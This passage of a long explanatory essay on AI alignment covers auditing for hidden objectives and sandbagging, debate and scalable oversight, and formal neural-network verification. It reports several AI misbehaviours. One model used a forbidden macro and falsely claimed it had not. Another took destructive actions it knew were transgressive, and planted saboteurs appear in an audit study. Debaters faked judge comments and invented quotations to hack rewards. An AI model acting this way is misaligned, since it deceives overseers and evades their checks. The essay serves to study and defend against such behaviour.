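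*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a team of auditors at Britain's AI Security Institute could not reliably tell models that concealed their abilities from harmless ones. Probes were more useful than reading transcripts, but they also raised false alarms.

### Audits before release

Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a model that is about to be released, but auditors can still check a reading of its internals against other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. The auditors suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data.

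NLAs also suggest when a model treats a situation as a test and may be behaving well for that reason. Fraser-Taliente's team sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. That happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own words. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The measure is still rough, because on one evaluation it showed less awareness than the model expressed openly.

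Other findings bear more directly on a model's objectives. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one anyway and added a line to its work saying it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading whoever would grade the task, though the model had written nothing about doing so. Bazzani and Mossing report that auditors also used NLAs to find hidden reasoning about a grader in Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Such actions might look like clumsiness from the outside, but Anthropic also found that the model's internals indicated awareness that they were transgressive.

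Audits like these also need to be tested for what they miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary identified only one saboteur, because the evidence on the other two got lost among thousands of transcripts. But the auditor relied on transcripts of behaviour, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether interpretability would expose a careful saboteur.

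### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behaviour that had arisen on its own. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed what a short piece of code did. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The misleading names had evidently caused the error. The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

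Activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone, across three families of predicting models. The tools usually revealed both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change mattered. These results are a serious concern for anyone who wants to read objectives, because knowing a system's objective should help predict what it will do when circumstances change. However, the researchers barred the agent from steering, because an agent that can intervene could come close to running the experiment itself.

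Planted behaviours may be easier to read than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares models that show the same quirk equally strongly but learned it in different ways, and finds large differences in how well activation oracles detect it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly measured whether the planted behaviour appeared, and seldom whether the model's activations still resembled those of a normal model. A success rate from an auditing game therefore may not hold for a commercial model.

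### How ambitious interpretability should be

Amodei's essay came with a target for Anthropic to be able to detect most problems in AI models reliably by 2027, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. That year is now weeks away. Anthropic's tools have found real problems in real models, but methods that gave no measurable help with Gemma's ordinary mistakes in August 2026 are not yet reliable. In January 2026 Amodei published another long essay on the risks of AI, and Fortune (2026) remarked on how often it cited the "constitution" that Anthropic has written for Claude as a safeguard. A constitution is a way to shape a model's objective, but somebody still has to check what objective the model ends up with.

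In *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discussed how enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had waned after findings cast doubt on their practical value. At the end of that year, the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of powerful AI and measures progress on tasks that today's models can already do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting and probes, and to invent new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises tests, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

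Some researchers think this gives up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved little if they had pursued only plans likely to produce results within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers have to beat simple behavioural methods on every task, they will keep whatever scores well and neglect understanding. The critics are right that certifying an objective requires understanding. A tool that raises an auditor's success rate by seven percentage points is useful, but it does not explain what the network is doing. But nobody has fully explained a large network, including Nanda's team, which tried.

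Nanda had set out the wider argument in May 2025, partly in reply to Amodei, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He doubts that any current line of research will yield highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools make errors, and there is usually no known right answer to check their results against. He used to believe that interpretability was the realistic route to high reliability. He now thinks he was holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either, and he recommends combining many imperfect methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that September, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and said that the hope of fully understanding models had not really worked out.

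One reader of his post defended interpretability by arguing that companies train commercial models much harder to appear friendly than researchers train their test models. Outward behaviour might therefore reveal less about commercial models, and internals comparatively more. This is plausible, but AuditBench gives it little support. When Sheshadri's team trained models more intensively to conceal their behaviour, the interpretability tools lost their advantage over plain chat.

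### Ruling out other objectives

In an auditing game the auditors win once they find the planted objective. To certify a model, they would have to show that it has no other objective that matters, and failing to find one does not show this. Nanda asks whether one would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before ruling out deception.

A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Others answered that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model they address. The part that people believe they understand could also contain a hidden objective, for example in the exact strengths of its features. And many pieces that each make sense might together do something nobody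 foresaw.

Methods that need no hypothesis reduce the problem somewhat. Nobody had to guess that Opus 4.6 mistook an English speaker for a Russian, because the NLA descriptions mentioned it unprompted. But what these methods reveal can depend on which layer they read. In the replay of the auditing game, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's individual biases but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who read only that layer could have missed the objective.

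One can also give up on certainty and ask how much a clean audit should lower suspicion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find 58 per cent of such objectives, the best rate in AuditBench, with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that an objective is there falls to

> (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent

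To bring it down to one in a thousand, the audit would have to miss fewer than one hidden objective in a hundred. Repeating the same audit would not achieve this if it misses the same objectives each time, which is a good reason to combine different methods. The calculation also assumes that accidental objectives are as easy to find as planted ones, and the work on naturally occurring behaviour makes that doubtful.

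Nanda acknowledges that the outlook could change if large numbers of AI systems can do interpretability research before superintelligence arrives. They could, for instance, inspect every feature of a sparse autoencoder in detail. That would ease the shortage of skilled human labour, but people would then need grounds to trust those systems.

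## The case for supervising strong systems with weaker judges

If AI systems take over interpretability research, as Nanda thinks they might, the people judging their findings may well know less than the systems do. The same problem already arises in training. A developer who rewards the answers a judge approves of gets a system that produces such answers. They are good answers as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. Once the system outperforms the judge, it can also earn reward with answers that only look good, which researchers call reward hacking.

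Advocates of scalable oversight argue that the judge does not need to be as capable as the system it judges. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and a second AI system can do most of the checking. If the second system is rewarded for exposing mistakes, and improves along with the first, the judge only has to decide which system is right about one alleged mistake at a time. The training signal could then stay trustworthy long after the judge could no longer do the task alone. This would close the gap between what Shah's team call the ideal objective and the design objective, but it would not by itself ensure that the trained system adopts the design objective.

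### A debate about fuel

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. The two debaters are often copies of one model, and one gains whatever reward the other loses.

Suppose a supplier has made eight fuel deliveries to the greenhouse, and an AI system called Alice reports that they add up to 935 litres. The true total is 915. The judge has time to read only one receipt. A second system, Bob, disputes the total. Under the rules, Alice must split any disputed figure into two parts that add up to it, and Bob chooses which part to dispute next.

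| Disputed claim | Alice's split | True figures | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries 1 to 8: 935 litres | 465 + 470 | 465 and 450 | Deliveries 5 to 8 |
| Deliveries 5 to 8: 470 litres | 235 + 235 | 235 and 215 | Deliveries 7 and 8 |
| Deliveries 7 and 8: 235 litres | 110 + 125 | 90 and 125 | Delivery 7 |

The judge reads the receipt for delivery 7, sees 90 litres instead of 110, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have put the extra 20 litres somewhere else, but at least one figure would still have been wrong, because parts that add up to a wrong total can't all be right. If her total had been right, she could have given correct figures at every split, and Bob would have lost whichever part he chose. Her best strategy is therefore to report the true total. With a million deliveries, the debate would take 20 rounds and the judge would still read one receipt.

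Most claims are harder to divide into parts than a sum is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a computer program might go. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends it by tracing the function step by step. Bob disputes a single step, a call to a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the company runs without reading the rest of the program.

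### The complexity analogy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. They treated the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which complexity theorists count as fast. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in P. If one adviser gives it evidence to check, it can confirm the "yes" answers to questions in NP. If two debaters argue before it and both play perfectly, it can decide any question in PSPACE, as Guan and Hou (2026) recount in *When Debate Fails*. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

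A board game shows why two debaters help so much. Suppose the game lasts 100 moves, with two options at each move, and the judge must decide whether the first player can force a win. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible games, too many for the judge to go through. But Alice, who answers yes, can play first against Bob, who answers no. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her answer is right, so the judge only has to check the final position of one game. Complexity theorists can translate any question in PSPACE into a game of this kind.

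The result depends on assumptions that real debates do not meet. It assumes perfect play, which may require unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen's team consider this too strong an assumption. It also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. If people reliably make some mistake, a dishonest debater can steer every debate towards it. Finally, it assumes that the debaters compete, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

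### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the fuel debate because he could add up each half and see which one was wrong. But Alice can sometimes split a false claim so that neither debater can tell where the error is. Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after it came up in practice debates between people.

In their example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. He could soon find that 83 is a factor of 8,051, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two secret 300-digit primes on ordinary computers. Bob has to guess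 which interval contains a factor, and he will probably guess wrong in this round or a later one, in which case Alice wins even though both of them know her claim is false.

The judge can't fix this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about every true argument. Under an earlier remedy, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, Alice must write out her complete argument in a form that people can judge. For the computer program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, which gives up most of what made debate attractive.

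### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the mistake and only states how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates probabilities for these.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low.
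4. The chosen subclaim becomes the next claim to break down, until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Apart from a small initial reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice earns her reward by catching Bob in an inconsistency:

> Alice's reward for a round = stake × s × (v − p)

Here p is the probability Bob earlier assigned to the claim. To find v, a trusted random draw picks answers to the subclaims according to Bob's new probabilities, and v is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they make it false. In the last round, v comes from human judgement. The number s is 1 if Alice said p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Bob loses what Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round.

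In the debate about the prime number, Bob can now give each of the ten intervals a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. Alice has to choose one interval, which most likely doesn't contain the factor, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice divides that interval into ten again, he can be off by as little as 0.01. She gains almost nothing from the trick, and Bob never has to find the factor.

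This also lets Bob defeat some true arguments. Take a correct proof with 60 steps, all of which must hold. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He is then nearly right about each step and completely wrong about the conclusion, so Alice gains little by disputing any single step. The claim that most of 60 studies support a drug is sturdier if 40 of them do. Bob has to overturn ten of the 40 to remove the majority, so he has to give each of these studies a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong. Alice can profit from an error of that size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if

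> errors of at most ε in each subclaim change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε.

For the proof ρ is 60, and for the drug studies it is 4.

The main theorem has two halves. Suppose Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable. Over d rounds, she can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however clever Bob is. The other half limits what any Alice can earn, honest or not. There is always a Bob who can hold her average reward to

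> c/ρ^(d+1) + η

where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This half does not require stability. If the only available arguments are fragile, the protocol rejects them even when they are true, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

This leads to a result about equilibrium, where Bob plays his best response to Alice and Alice has chosen her strategy expecting him to. If she has a stable argument that she understands for nearly every question, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε can be as small as the other conditions allow. Alice's average reward could also give a developer a hint of whether training had worked, but a high reward is informative only if Bob has become good at his job.

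An earlier preprint defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined as co-authors. The bound on Bob's computing effort in the corrected theorem still grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so an argument from 60 studies would have to go through the debate in small bundles. Brown-Cohen's team suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This division makes sense because mathematical proofs are fragile in the sense that hurts Alice here.

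### Assistants, critics and weak teachers

Recursive reward modelling trains assistants to help the judge. Say a judge cannot assess a 300-page design for a dam, but can tell whether a one-page summary is accurate and whether a calculation uses the right inputs. Developers train one assistant for each of these smaller tasks, using reward models fitted to the judge's ratings. The judge then rates complete designs with the assistants' help, and developers use those ratings to train a reward model for a system that designs dams. That system can later help people judge even larger projects. Guan and Hou note that mistakes may spread from one stage to the next. If each stage preserved 95 per cent of correct verdicts and no errors were corrected, only 77 per cent of verdicts would still be correct after five stages.

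A critique model writes comments on an answer, and the judge reads them before scoring it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which such comments helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were harder to criticise. It is not obvious which effect is stronger as models grow.

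Weak-to-strong training gives the judge no help. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, mistakes included, and hope that it ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that weak labels can draw out a strong model's abilities. This can work because the strong model has usually picked up the relevant concept in pre-training, so the labels only need to identify it. Suppose the teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets one in five wrong at random. The strong model can't predict those errors, and "positive" still fits the labels better than any other simple rule. But if the teacher gets every sarcastic review wrong, a capable student can learn to copy the mistake. The worry for alignment is that people will often make systematic mistakes like this when they judge systems cleverer than themselves.

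### Judges in debate experiments

Experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because the debaters were much weaker than current models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve human judges' answers to questions about a long text. In 2023, another team found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Studies in 2024 found clear gains when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and more mixed results when everyone had the same information.

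Also in 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. This comparison needs a judge that doesn't simply believe the adviser. In an earlier experiment, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed a lone adviser about 90 per cent of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a better calibrated judge, and debate was still the only method they tested in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

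Engels and colleagues looked at what happens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that tries to escape oversight, and rated the players on the Elo scale from chess:

> overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. The team worked out how each model's rating in each game depended on its general ability, as measured by public votes on chatbot answers. They then calculated how well nested oversight would work. In this scheme, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed.

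For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia (a party game about hidden roles), 10.0 per cent for spotting backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent for a simulated escape from an AI company. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who tosses a coin would also win half the debates, which makes debate's higher rate less impressive. The effect of capability on debate results is more encouraging. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were hardly better at misleading them. However, these models had only been prompted and had not been trained to win.

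Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares the judge's score in this setup with its score under consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
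|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer approving wrong solutions, the error that matters most in training because it rewards bad work. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying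 on a critic, a developer could easily test whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its objections.

### Training with an opponent

The original proposal was about training, and good evidence on that is recent. Kenton's team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. In the main experiments, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

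In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who added a critique before the vote and whose reward was the share of votes against Alice.

Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 74.7 per cent with debate. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton's team put more weight on what happened after the peak. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because Alice had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did later. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000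 words to 500. With debate, these tricks mostly didn't develop, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so this stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

Bob's behaviour is less reassuring. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded for votes against Alice, and he learned to attack nearly everything. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left him little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton's team think fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

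They also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed him. When Alice gave a rebuttal, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the normal judge, though she also used capitals and accusations.

The theory needs honest arguments to have an advantage, and one side experiment bears directly on this. The team rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. He improved slowly, even though a separate test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

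Other training runs went worse. In work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton's team discuss, the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Guan and Hou tried the prover-estimator protocol itself on questions about long texts, with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover barely changed. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty at equilibrium may not lead gradient-based training to that equilibrium. They may be right, but their experiment is a weak test of this, because the small models often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscation to matter.

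The successful experiments of 2026 lasted at most a few turns, whereas the theorems depend on narrowing a long argument over many rounds. So far there is decent evidence that a trained critic can protect a weak judge in maths, but very little on whether trained debaters can guide a judge through an argument too long to read.

### From good answers to a certified objective

Suppose that training did reach the equilibrium in Brown-Cohen's theorem. The guarantee would then be

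> P(Alice's answer to x is correct) > 1 − 5ε, for questions x drawn from μ.

Here μ is the distribution of questions used in training. Unlike a formal proof, the guarantee allows exceptions, and it covers only questions like those in training. Whether an answer counts as "correct" also depends on human judgement at the end of each debate, so if people share a mistaken belief, the guarantee can hold for answers that are wrong.

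The formula does not include Alice's reason for answering correctly. She may aim to tell the truth, to win debates, or to look trustworthy until somebody gives her access to something valuable. All three objectives can earn the same reward in training, just as all three greenhouse controllers had the same winter record. Debate can remove the incentive to mislead a judge on the training questions, which is a real achievement, but a system with the third objective would have had no reason to mislead the judge on those questions anyway.

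Kenton's team tried a mild version of this problem by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her best accuracy was close to what she reached without it. But an instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn when following it lowers reward on every problem. An objective that affects Alice's behaviour only outside training would not lower her reward. The team did not test misbehaviour learned in training, which they leave to future work.

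Elasky and colleagues note that the safety case Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 also relies on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the system is not exploration hacking, which means holding back its best answers. Developers could test for this by mixing in strong answers from other sources and seeing whether the system suddenly improves, but it might also improve because it had honestly never found those answers. Reading the system's reasoning might show which explanation is right, but the AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI systems are losing some of the properties that let overseers monitor them.

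Online training addresses the other gap, between the training questions and real use. Developers would keep running debates after release on the questions users ask, so that μ changes along with the system's work. If the system begins to give bad answers, it loses debates and training corrects it. This limits how many bad answers it gives before the correction, which may be enough for advice that people can check or withdraw, but not for a system whose first bad action could shut down a power grid. Because every correction changes the weights, developers would also never have a finished network whose objective anyone could certify permanently.

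## How large a network can be verified today

Formal verification needs no judge and works on a finished network, but a verifier may fail to prove anything if the network is too large. Some researchers expect better tools and hardware to make large models verifiable. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, for example, say the practical limit is the memory of a single graphics processor, and several processors can share that load. Others think large language models are fundamentally different from the networks verifiers handle now. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), one reason is that a neural network is massive and has no meaningful parts. Engineers can verify a large program by proving something about each function and combining the results, but a trained network is not divided into functions.

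### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on network size comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition that supplied the test problems described earlier. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten used a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics card, and the other three used a machine with no graphics card. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often less than two minutes.

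A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems gets 100. The main track had 24 sets, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved, out of 3,373 | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
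| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck is new, and how it came about may matter more than its rank. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly running Opus 4.8. It came within 3 per cent of the winner's score and gave no wrong answers. It largely combines techniques that other teams invented, though its way of splitting cases on a graphics card may be new. AI agents have evidently made a good verifier much cheaper to build. They have not yet raised the limit on size, since Vibecheck did slightly worse than α,β-CROWN on both the largest network and the transformers.

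SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It still solved 46 per cent of the competition's problems, so many of them are no longer a hard test for the best tools.

### What the network sizes mean

| Test problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs the proof must cover | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
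| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five sensor readings | 186 of 186 |
| Drone stability | 275 | Regions of a state described by six numbers | 80 of 80 |

VGG16's 138 million parameters are a poor measure of how hard it is to verify, because each parameter is a fixed number that adds little difficulty beyond the memory it takes up. The difficulty comes from neurons whose sign can change within the set of inputs, and a tiny change to a photograph probably leaves most of VGG16's neurons on the same side of zero. Two other test problems include networks with more than 65 million parameters, but the networks in one take only two numbers as input and those in the other take five. The proofs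 about VGG16 cover only 18 specific combinations of a photograph and a permitted change.

The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, because nearly all of today's language models are transformers too. A transformer lets each part of its input draw on other parts through an operation called attention. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made these networks small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of the images correctly. The permitted change in brightness is one step on a 255-step scale, which is too small to notice.

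The team left out images that a simple method could already certify, so the success rate of 123 in 200 somewhat understates what the tools can do with these networks. Language models are still far larger. The open model gpt-oss-120B, for example, has about 1.6 million times as many parameters as the larger of these transformers.

The drone problem is the closest of these to an objective, and it has the smallest network in the table. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its stability properties.

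### Certified accuracy

Certified training makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the competition's network classified 57.19 per cent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.49 per cent for changes of up to 8/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object, a similar network reached 41.21 per cent accuracy and 27.81 per cent certified accuracy, even though the permitted change was only 1/255.

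Most of the gap on CIFAR-10 exists because the network is not robust, so more computing power would not close it. Only 134 of the 10,000 tasks for that network ran out of time. For about 20 per cent of the images, the network gave the right answer but the verifier found that a small change could make it wrong.

The verifier ran out of time more often on other networks in the same study. Across six networks, it failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each, spending about 35 days of computing on those unfinished tasks. On CIFAR-10, widening the network more than doubled the number of unfinished tasks for changes of up to 2/255, but made almost no difference at 8/255. Larger networks can therefore be harder to verify, but size alone does not predict the difficulty.

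### Progress since 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main and 9 additional sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, with 24 main and 6 additional sets. Total scores from the two years are not comparable, because each extra set can add as many as 100 points to a tool's total.

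The largest network in the competition has not grown, but verification has become much faster. The competition added VGG16 in 2022 and the vision transformers in 2023. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, a property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled each of these 186 problems within a 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. Kaulen and colleagues describe an improvement to α,β-CROWN that more than halved the time it takes to verify the stability of neural controllers.

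Optimists can fairly reply that the competition is a poor test of the upper limit, because the people who propose problems choose networks that a single graphics card can handle in minutes, and no entrant has used a data centre. The lack of growth in the record over four years under those rules is weak evidence that it can't grow.

### Whether to believe a verifier

Verifiers can have bugs. A verifier that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers check by running the network on it. If it claims to have proved a property, the organisers can discover an error only if another tool finds a counterexample. False proofs are therefore harder to notice than false violations, which makes them more dangerous. Most of Agate's 955 failures were harmless ones, caused by a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

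Some tools do not guarantee soundness. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and declares a property proved if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, yet SobolBox earned points for 204 of them. The scoring awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for one shown to be wrong, so guessing gains points on average if the chance of being shown wrong is below 1 in 16. Unsound answers may be tolerable in a competition, but an aircraft regulator could hardly accept them.

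The vision transformers show how this can distort results. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may be right, but the α,β-CROWN team had removed the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a tool that answered "proved" every time could also have scored 200. The team warns that the remaining problems may not reveal unsound verifiers.

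One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino built a set called SAT ReLU by turning 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as Katz's team did in their proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple made 14 errors. In SoundnessBench, the set with deliberately hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT made eight errors and α,β-CROWN made its only one. CORA, a tool from Munich, found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it never declared a false property proved, as soundness requires.

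Under earlier rules, the tolerance for rounding errors could allow two contradictory answers to count as correct. Suppose the output must stay below 2 and its true maximum is 1.99995. One verifier correctly proves the property, while another reports an input that produces 1.99995 as a violation because that output is within the tolerance. Since 2026 the organisers have required the input to meet the specification exactly, and they compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

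This makes the scoring repeatable, but it does not ensure that the proofs hold on the computers that will run the network. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, and Szász's team showed how a network can be designed to exploit the difference. PyRAT's developers account for rounding, but promise soundness in this respect only when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. They used a machine of that kind for their 2025 entry and one with a graphics card for their 2026 entry.

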